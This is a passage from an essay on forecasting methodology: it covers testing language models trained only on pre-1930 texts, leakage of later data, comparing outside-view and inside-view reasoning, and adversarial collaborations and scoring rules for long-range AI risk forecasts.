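*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. For a 100-character description, that difference makes the later event about 100 trillion times less probable under the model. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, showed a similar rise. A modern model's average stayed roughly flat across the same centuries, which suggests that the old models' averages rose because they had not read later texts.

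A model's surprise at later text is a useful check on whether its training cutoff worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies this check to a model of classical Chinese, using a single history that narrates events on both sides of 1840 so that the style stays much the same. Relative to a modern model, surprise was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. The paper interprets this as a measure of how much of each year's record the model was trained on, not of how well it forecasts.

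### Why surprise is not a forecast

Someone in 1930 who was 90 percent sure of another European war by 1950 would still have given a tiny probability to the exact sentence "Germany invades Poland, and Britain and France declare war". The war could have begun in many other ways, and the same beginning could have been described in many other words. A probability forecast adds up all these possibilities, while the surprise score covers only one wording of one of them.

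Vocabulary affects the score too. A model whose training text never mentioned Sputnik would assign a low probability to a sentence containing the name, even if it gave artificial satellites a good chance. The test includes only events that happened, so it can't show how many events the model wrongly predicted.

Researchers could get closer to a forecast by pairing each true description with a false one in nearly the same words, such as one that names the loser of an election as the winner. If the model gives the true version a probability of P and the false one Q, they can compute a Brier score from P / (P + Q). They would still have to choose the false versions fairly.

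The leveling off after the 1960s therefore doesn't mean that talkie could forecast the 2000s as well as the 1970s. Perhaps most of the vocabulary and institutions were already unfamiliar to it by the 1960s, so later decades added little that was new. Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt and plan better measures of how forecasts worsen the further ahead they look.

talkie's direct answers are not encouraging. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it described a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest ship of 1919 could already have made that trip in less than six, so a forecast of no change would have been better.

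### A test of the outside view

The archives of old predictions contain no fair comparison between arguing from precedent and arguing from causes. Models with old cutoffs would allow one. Researchers would first write questions with deadlines, such as whether anyone would use a weapon at least a hundred times as powerful by weight as TNT before 1950. They would then give identical copies of a model different instructions:

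- One copy gets a reference class, such as every record in explosive power up to 1930, and a count of how often a new record beat the old one by that much.
- Another has to work out what limits the power of an explosive and whether any known process could exceed that limit.
- A third gets only the question, as a baseline.

Each copy would answer with a probability, and the researchers would compare the copies' average Brier scores over the same events. They would have to finalize the instructions before seeing any forecasts, and try several wordings of each, because small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answers.

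Unlike the forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the copies of the model would not choose their own methods. They would also have the same knowledge, so any consistent difference in their scores would come from the instructions. The result would still only show how one model uses the two methods, and people may use them differently.

Someone today would also have to choose the reference class, and knowing what happened could bias that choice. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model to name the class itself, using the same prompt for every question.

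A model's cutoff determines which causes it can reason about. Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction depended on the neutron, which physicists had discovered only the year before, so talkie, with its earlier cutoff, could not have reached the idea the same way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of Polish from before 1918, lists another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could use such a family to ask about the atomic bomb at successive cutoffs and record when each method first gave it a serious probability.

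### Leaks from later texts

The test is fair only if the training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. talkie's output named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although he took office in 1933, after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that the model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the documents for anachronisms, but libraries misdate some books, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts by mistake.

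Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to periodicals that their archive had dated by the first volume. A government series on mineral resources, begun in 1882, was the likely source of a fact about Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the House of Representatives, begun in 1789, was probably the source of the leak about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Later knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and they concede that the grading influenced talkie's behavior. Luo and colleagues instead took all their example answers from documents written before 1913.

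Luo and colleagues also asked several models about 1,744 events. Their lenient standard required an answer to add something correct to the description in the question, and their strict standard also required the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Earlier events recalled (lenient) | Later events recalled (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
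| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures for later events are only partly reassuring. A model that can't recall most of its intended training text would also fail to recall most of any later text that leaked in, and that text could still influence its forecasts.

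### Leaks in tests of current models

Researchers who test current models on questions that already have answers face the same problem and have measured it more thoroughly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected 393 such questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41 percent, at least one page directly stated the answer. For example, an article from 2016 had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

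A model then forecast the answers to 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.11 when it was given leaked pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. The score was 0.24 with clean pages, which was no better than with no pages and hardly better than answering 50 percent every time.

Small leaks matter more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times the original error, and because the Brier score squares errors, it is multiplied by:

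(1 − w)²

Suppose a model without leaks would give an event a 20 percent chance, and the event happens. Its score is 0.64. If leaked text moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60 percent, the score falls to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. If the model already gave the event a 90 percent chance, a leak could improve the score by at most 0.01. Leaks therefore exaggerate a model's skill most on surprising events that many people wrote about, such as the upheavals that talkie would have to forecast.

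Many researchers check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can wrongly suggest a leak. Four of five leading models did better on the older questions in a set even though every question had resolved after their training ended, probably because their general knowledge was fresher for those questions. A small gap is also weak evidence that nothing leaked. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports average scores within 0.03 of each other before and after the cutoff for every Claude model tested, but heavily traded questions were harder than others only when the models could not have read the answers.

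*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two remedies: removing details that identify an event and training only on earlier text. Removing names may work for company news, but a question about the first atomic bomb would be easy to recognize even without names.

One small test has already compared base rates with details, using a model trained on earlier text. *NoLBERT Calls It* (2026) uses 70,231 contracts on whether company executives would say a given word in their next call with investors, all for calls in 2025 and 2026. The model was trained first on text from 1976 to 1995 and then on company calls up to 2023. Reading a company's last two calls improved the Brier score by 2.7 percent over using only the record of how often the word had come up. The details helped a little, but these events were routine and had many precedents.

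Even a model that has seen no later text can get hints from the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. The researchers also found question sets that a program had written from later news stories, including a question about a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask a model trained on texts up to 1930 about a weapon a hundred times as powerful as TNT without knowing about Hiroshima, so testers need a rule for choosing questions that doesn't depend on what happened.

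### Weak models and a single history

talkie is also a poor substitute for an informed person of 1930. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning was 50 percent, about the same as a much smaller model from 2019 and well below the 66 percent of a small modern one. Scanning errors are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary scans as from text that people have transcribed, or 70 percent after simple cleaning.

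This weakness would bias a comparison toward the outside view, because working out the consequences of nuclear physics takes far more ability than turning a list of past cases into a frequency. If the causal copy did worse, we wouldn't know whether the problem was causal reasoning itself or this model's poor reasoning. Repeating the test with larger models would help, since a gap that shrank as models improved would suggest that the model was the problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still reason far less well than Szilard.

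Models with recent cutoffs lose less performance. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, found that investment portfolios built with date-limited models did nearly as well as those built with models trained on later text. But a model with a 2015 cutoff leaves only about a decade of outcomes against which to score its forecasts.

More questions can't fully make up for having only one history. Suppose researchers ask 800 questions in 20 groups of 40, and each group depends on one development, such as the Second World War. If the difference between the two methods' scores has a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective number of independent questions is:

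800 / (1 + 39 × 0.2) ≈ 91

The correlation and the grouping are both invented, but the Second World War did affect borders, rockets, computers and atomic research together. A 30 percent probability of the war may have been reasonable for a model forecasting from 1930, but we can't tell from a single outcome.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Current models are much more capable. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that some had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. At the time, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no AI system had done before. Its overall accuracy was not significantly different from the superforecasters'. Systems join the main leaderboard 50 days after they submit forecasts, so a high rank can depend on questions that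 resolved within weeks.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. Some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, mostly require sports statistics. Good Judgment also notes that professional forecasters have beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would at least replace the human forecasts from 2024.

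The two sides also disagree about what counts as forecasting. An earlier model's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and Good Judgment suspects the newer systems also rely on market prices. The institute thinks market questions often require judgment about one-off events. Copying may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate probability for next month, but there may be no useful market price to copy for a change several decades away.

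## What a relevant dataset would have to contain

The nine bodies of data differ in how many cases they offer and in how closely those cases resemble radical change.

| Data | One case is | Number of cases | How far ahead | Reference class fixed in advance? | Baseline? | Structural break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments and errands | A person's task | A few hundred | Days to months | In one experiment | Yes | No |
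| Large projects | A project | Up to 4,677 in one dataset | Years | Yes, for British transport since 2004 | Yes | No |
| World politics | A forecast of an event | About 28,000, mostly up to 5 years ahead; 82 at 25 years | 1 to 25 years | Only for simple rules | Yes | Mostly avoided |
| Technology prices | A price forecast | 6,391, for 53 technologies | 1 to 20 years | Partly | Rival rules | Small ones |
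| Old technology forecasts | A prediction | 81 to 1,055 per archive | A few years to about 50 | No | Rarely | A few, not separated out |
| Sudden jumps | A trend | 38, with 10 events causing large jumps | No forecasts | No | The earlier trend | Yes |
| World output and population | A stretch of growth | One series, two great transitions | Up to centuries | No | Not in the original test | Yes |
| AI progress since 2022 | A question | 38 in the largest set, including four AI results | Months to three years | Only for simple rules | Yes | Possibly, from 2026 |
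| Models trained on old texts | A described event | Nearly 5,000, but no probability forecasts | Decades | Not yet | A modern model | Yes |

None of the datasets has both many cases and many breaks. That is because researchers get thousands of cases by recording things that happen over and over, such as price changes and road budgets, and a process that keeps repeating usually has not yet broken. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend data. At that rate, finding 100 jumps would take 500 trends with 200 years of records each, and probably more, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump.

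Models trained on old texts seem to avoid this trade-off, but their thousands of events belong to a single history.

Researchers could ease the shortage of cases by collecting disputes about whether a major change will happen, instead of changes that did happen. People argue about far more upheavals than occur, and researchers can test a forecasting method just as well on a predicted upheaval that never happened as on one that did.

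### Counting who was right

In 2010 a commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* proposed gathering past disagreements in which one side had relied on a vague historical similarity, then counting how often each side had been right. This resembles the dataset Hanson proposed in 2005, except that each prediction is paired with an opposing one, a comparison that most archives of old forecasts lack. Both people are predicting the same event, so neither gains an advantage from an easy question.

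The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reply that all these disagreements differed radically from the one about AI, and thought this might not be a very good response if the outside view had usually won. Yudkowsky asked which outside view the commenter would then apply to AI, since there were several. He also gave reasons to expect that people would build the dataset badly.

Filling a dataset with cases like the printing press and the Industrial Revolution builds part of the conclusion into the data, he argued, because these cases are famous for breaking with the past. He added that supporters of the outside view could fairly object to the same choice, since the famous breaks may be the ones nobody could have predicted.

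Yudkowsky also worried that people who knew the outcomes would choose evidence to suit their side. A supporter of the outside view could find a reference class that would have given the right answer, or count a successful forecaster as an outside-view user for merely mentioning a precedent. A supporter of the inside view could pick out the one theorist who happened to be right and call the rest incompetent. People could also treat "wacky prophets" as typical users of the inside view, although a sensible person at the time would have ignored them. Yudkowsky conceded that cranks find it a bit easier to go wrong with new ideas than with precedents, so even a fair count might find more of them on the inside-view side.

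He wanted the method to be open to inspection and both sides to say beforehand what they expected. Nobody appears to have built the dataset, but his objections can be restated quite directly as rules for building it.

### Choosing the disputes

To avoid favoring famous disputes, researchers could draw volumes at random from an archive, such as the proceedings of engineering societies or the hearings of a legislature. They would then take every dispute in which two people made incompatible predictions that a later reader could check. Because later events wouldn't affect which disputes were selected, the dataset would include failed expectations, like O'Neill's space colonies, as well as upheavals that did occur.

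Even this sample would leave out cases in which the answer was too obvious for anyone to argue about, which Yudkowsky called a very large class. The results would apply only to contested questions, where both methods presumably do worse than usual. To measure the omission, researchers could also record the undisputed predictions in the same volumes.

The dataset needs a rule for excluding cranks that relies only on what people knew at the time. For example, researchers could require a forecaster to have worked in the field, published on it, or made successful predictions before. They would apply the rule to both sides and average the forecasts of everyone who qualified, so that nobody could pick the winners in hindsight. Any such rule will exclude some people who turned out to be right. Szilard would have qualified in 1933 as a working physicist, but the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle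 shop, might not have.

### Coding arguments without knowing the outcome

To determine which method each side was using, judges could then read the arguments with names and outcomes removed and rate each one on a scale from pure precedent to pure causal reasoning. A scale is better than two categories because the two approaches form a continuum, as Hanson argued. At least two judges should rate every argument independently, and the researchers should publish how often the judges agreed.

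The history of computer chip speeds shows why it matters that the judges don't know the outcome. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues described how engineers could shrink transistors and keep their favorable properties, but warned that one kind of leakage current would not shrink in the same way. Chip speeds rose for decades and then stalled around 2004, partly because of this leakage. The industry had warned in its 2001 roadmap that progress could hit a "Red Brick Wall" as early as 2003. Yet the roadmaps published between 2001 and 2005 also included tables of future chip speeds that proved far too high.

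A judge who knows the outcome can cite the warnings as a success for causal reasoning or the tables as a failure of expert forecasting. The roadmaps also describe the figures in the tables as targets, not predictions, which makes judging them harder. A judge who did not know the outcome would have to decide what the industry had predicted before learning which side that decision helped.

Programs could do some of this work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments that optimists and pessimists about AI had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not about morals. The study only describes the debate, but it suggests researchers can sort large numbers of arguments without interviewing the people who made them.

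To avoid hindsight, researchers could use a model trained only on texts written before the outcome. Sorting arguments is probably easier for a weak model than forecasting is.

### Registering the reference classes

Many people who argued from precedent never named a reference class precisely enough to yield a probability. Researchers scoring them would have to choose the class themselves, and could easily choose one that fits the outcome. So several people who don't know the outcome should each write down a class and the frequency it implies, and publish both before anyone scores the dispute.

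Yudkowsky predicted that people appealing to historical similarities would mostly disagree with one another, as taw and Hanson had. For example, in the same thread, Hanson thought the obvious outside view on contact with aliens was to look at how previous contacts had gone. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't instead to extend the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology improved, which would imply extremely peaceful aliens.

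The registered classes would test his prediction directly. If independent people chose classes with similar frequencies, say between 10 and 20 percent, the outside view would at least give a definite answer for that dispute. If the frequencies ran from 5 to 95 percent, there would be no definite answer, and scoring their average would hide the disagreement.

### Rating dissimilarity

Yudkowsky trusts the outside view when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Researchers could turn this condition into a number:

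Relative dissimilarity = average difference between the new case and past cases / average difference among past cases

To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose judges rate differences from 0 to 10, considering who brings about the change, what causes it and what limits its speed. If a student's earlier essays differ from each other by 2 and the next essay differs from them by 2, the ratio of the second difference to the first is 1. If chemical explosives also differ from each other by 2 but the atomic bomb differs from them by 8, the ratio is 4.

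The ratio can make any case look ordinary if the cases in the reference class differ greatly from each other. Hanson's growth modes (animal brains, hunting, farming and industry) might differ from each other by 8 on average. If AI also differs from them by 8, the ratio is 1, the same as for the essay. Judges should therefore report both averages as well as the ratio. They should also rate every dispute before anyone scores it. Otherwise they may decide that a case was radically different because the outside view failed on it.

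Distance in time is easier to measure than dissimilarity but is a poor substitute for it, as the proliferation experts' record on 25-year forecasts showed. A new technology could change the causes behind a trend within a year.

### Accuracy against dissimilarity

With these ratings, researchers could plot the accuracy of each method against dissimilarity, with separate lines for the outside view, the inside view and a baseline. The people in the original dispute expect different plots:

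- For Yudkowsky, the outside view's line should start higher and fall until it meets or crosses the inside view's.
- For taw, the outside view's line should stay well above the inside view's throughout.
- For Hanson, the two lines should fall together.

Both lines might also fall to the baseline, which would mean that neither method works on very unfamiliar questions. A plot of the share of disputes each side won could not show this, because two good methods or two useless ones could each win 50 percent.

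Unlike the two-level model of transfer, the plot would allow the outside view's average advantage to change with dissimilarity. But AI may differ more from its precedents than any case in the sample differs from its own. Yudkowsky suggested that one could perhaps extrapolate the pattern to larger differences, but that would extend a trend beyond the data, which is the practice the dataset is supposed to test.

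### How many disputes would be enough?

Suppose the outside view really wins a share p of disputes, and researchers want to distinguish this from 50 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the methods are equally good, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent disputes they need is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

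If p is 0.60: [(0.98 + 0.41) / 0.10]² ≈ 194

If p is 0.75: [(0.98 + 0.36) / 0.25]² ≈ 29

So a careful team could detect a large advantage with a few dozen disputes. But finding no significant difference in 29 disputes would not rule out a 60 percent success rate, an advantage that would still matter to anyone choosing a method.

Yudkowsky's prediction takes more data to test because it concerns how the outside view's advantage changes. If the outside view wins 70 percent of disputes about familiar changes and 50 percent of those about unfamiliar ones, researchers need about 93 disputes in each group to detect the difference with the same reliability. If it wins 60 and 50 percent, they need about 388 in each.

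These figures apply only if the disputes are independent. If the disputes came in groups of five that depended on the same development, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2, researchers would need about 350 disputes instead of 194.

Disputes about unfamiliar changes would be the hardest to find. Arb's collection of predictions by three science fiction writers contained only 18 that were difficult, concerned technology itself and had a definite date. Reaching 93 would take more than five collections of that size, and more still if researchers also required an opponent who had made an incompatible prediction. The project would be large but not absurd, and finding such passages should get easier as language models get better at reading archives.

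### Adversarial collaboration

People also want to know whom to believe about questions that will not resolve for decades. One approach is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that both sides would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with AI skeptics and concerned experts for eight weeks in 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

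The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had started at 0.10 percent and the concerned group's at 25 percent, so neither moved far. Many participants said their changes of mind did not come from the project's arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The project was better at locating the disagreement. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance of AI exceeding human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because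 a more intelligent one arrived. Both starting points are outside views, so two months of careful discussion ended in something close to reference class tennis.

Collaborators on other topics report more changes in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit". These answers are self-reported, and most of the projects presumably ended with an experiment, which is impossible for a dispute about 2100.

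Tetlock and colleagues suggest stricter rules for the dispute over long-range forecasting. Each side would have to restate the other's case in terms the other accepts, agree in advance to limit its excuses for unfavorable results, and state how likely it considers each possible result. Reviewers would then score how honestly each side responded.

In their example, skeptics see a 10 percent chance that expertise will have more than a certain effect on accuracy beyond 25 years, while optimists see a 50 percent chance. Suppose an observer initially finds the two camps equally credible. If the study finds the effect, the observer's confidence in the optimists should rise to:

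0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

If it does not, their confidence should fall only to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

Hanson and Yudkowsky could make the same kind of bet on the outside view's record in the most dissimilar third of disputes. The bet would make it harder, though not impossible, for either of them to explain away the result.

Tetlock and colleagues also recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score for possible catastrophes. A logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who gave it 1 percent and 0.01 percent get almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, which penalizes the second forecaster much more for having nearly ruled it out. Logarithmic scoring would suit any dataset meant to test forecasts of unprecedented events, provided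 that the forecasters state probabilities finely enough.

### Early indicators

Researchers can look for events by 2030 that would change people's minds, rather than wait until 2100. The best events to ask about have a real chance of happening and a real chance of not happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and a warning sign a 10 percent chance. If seeing the sign would raise the catastrophe estimate to 5.5 percent, not seeing it should lower the estimate to 0.5 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1 percent. The forecaster may learn less on average from a sign that would raise the estimate to 50 percent but almost certainly won't appear.

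In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair). McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for such questions more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how informative the questions were.

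Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but they were still not very informative. On a scale where 100 percent is the value of learning the final answer, the best question overall scored 6.34 percent, while the best of the popular ones scored 0.28 percent. The top question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, so a yes would give warning only after many people had died. The best question resolving by 2030, about AI systems depriving many people of rights such as voting or access to their money, scored 3.55 percent.

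Eight raters are very few, and the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people do change their minds. If so, this would show that the questions influence beliefs, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate.

### Scoring people on predicting other forecasters

A more radical approach scores forecasters on how well they predict other good forecasters' answers, instead of on outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of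 a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate.

Errors are relative to the third group's average, and lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored on the panel's forecasts, and −0.34 for people with no incentive. The superforecasters' own median was −0.87. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the first three medians were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32. People scored on the panel's forecasts did slightly worse on this measure than people scored on outcomes, but they beat people with no incentive on both measures, so the method gave them a good reason to try hard, at least on questions where the panel itself was accurate.

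Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the same method for long-range scenarios. In those scenarios, nobody knows whether the panel is accurate, and forecasters earn the same reward for agreeing on a wrong number as on the right one. In the 2021 paper's example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and all three could win by answering zero. The paper argues that this problem disappears if at least one of them is known to work hard in good faith and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. But on AI risk, careful work led the institute's two groups to answers that differed by a factor of more than 100.

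The method can also discourage people from using an insight that others lack. Suppose a forecaster finds an important fact and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the forecaster should use it. If each person's chance is 1 percent, the chance that they all miss it rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, and the forecaster may do better by ignoring the fact. A physicist in Szilard's position in 1933 would have had good reason to agree with Rutherford if scored on predicting the forecasts of other leading physicists.
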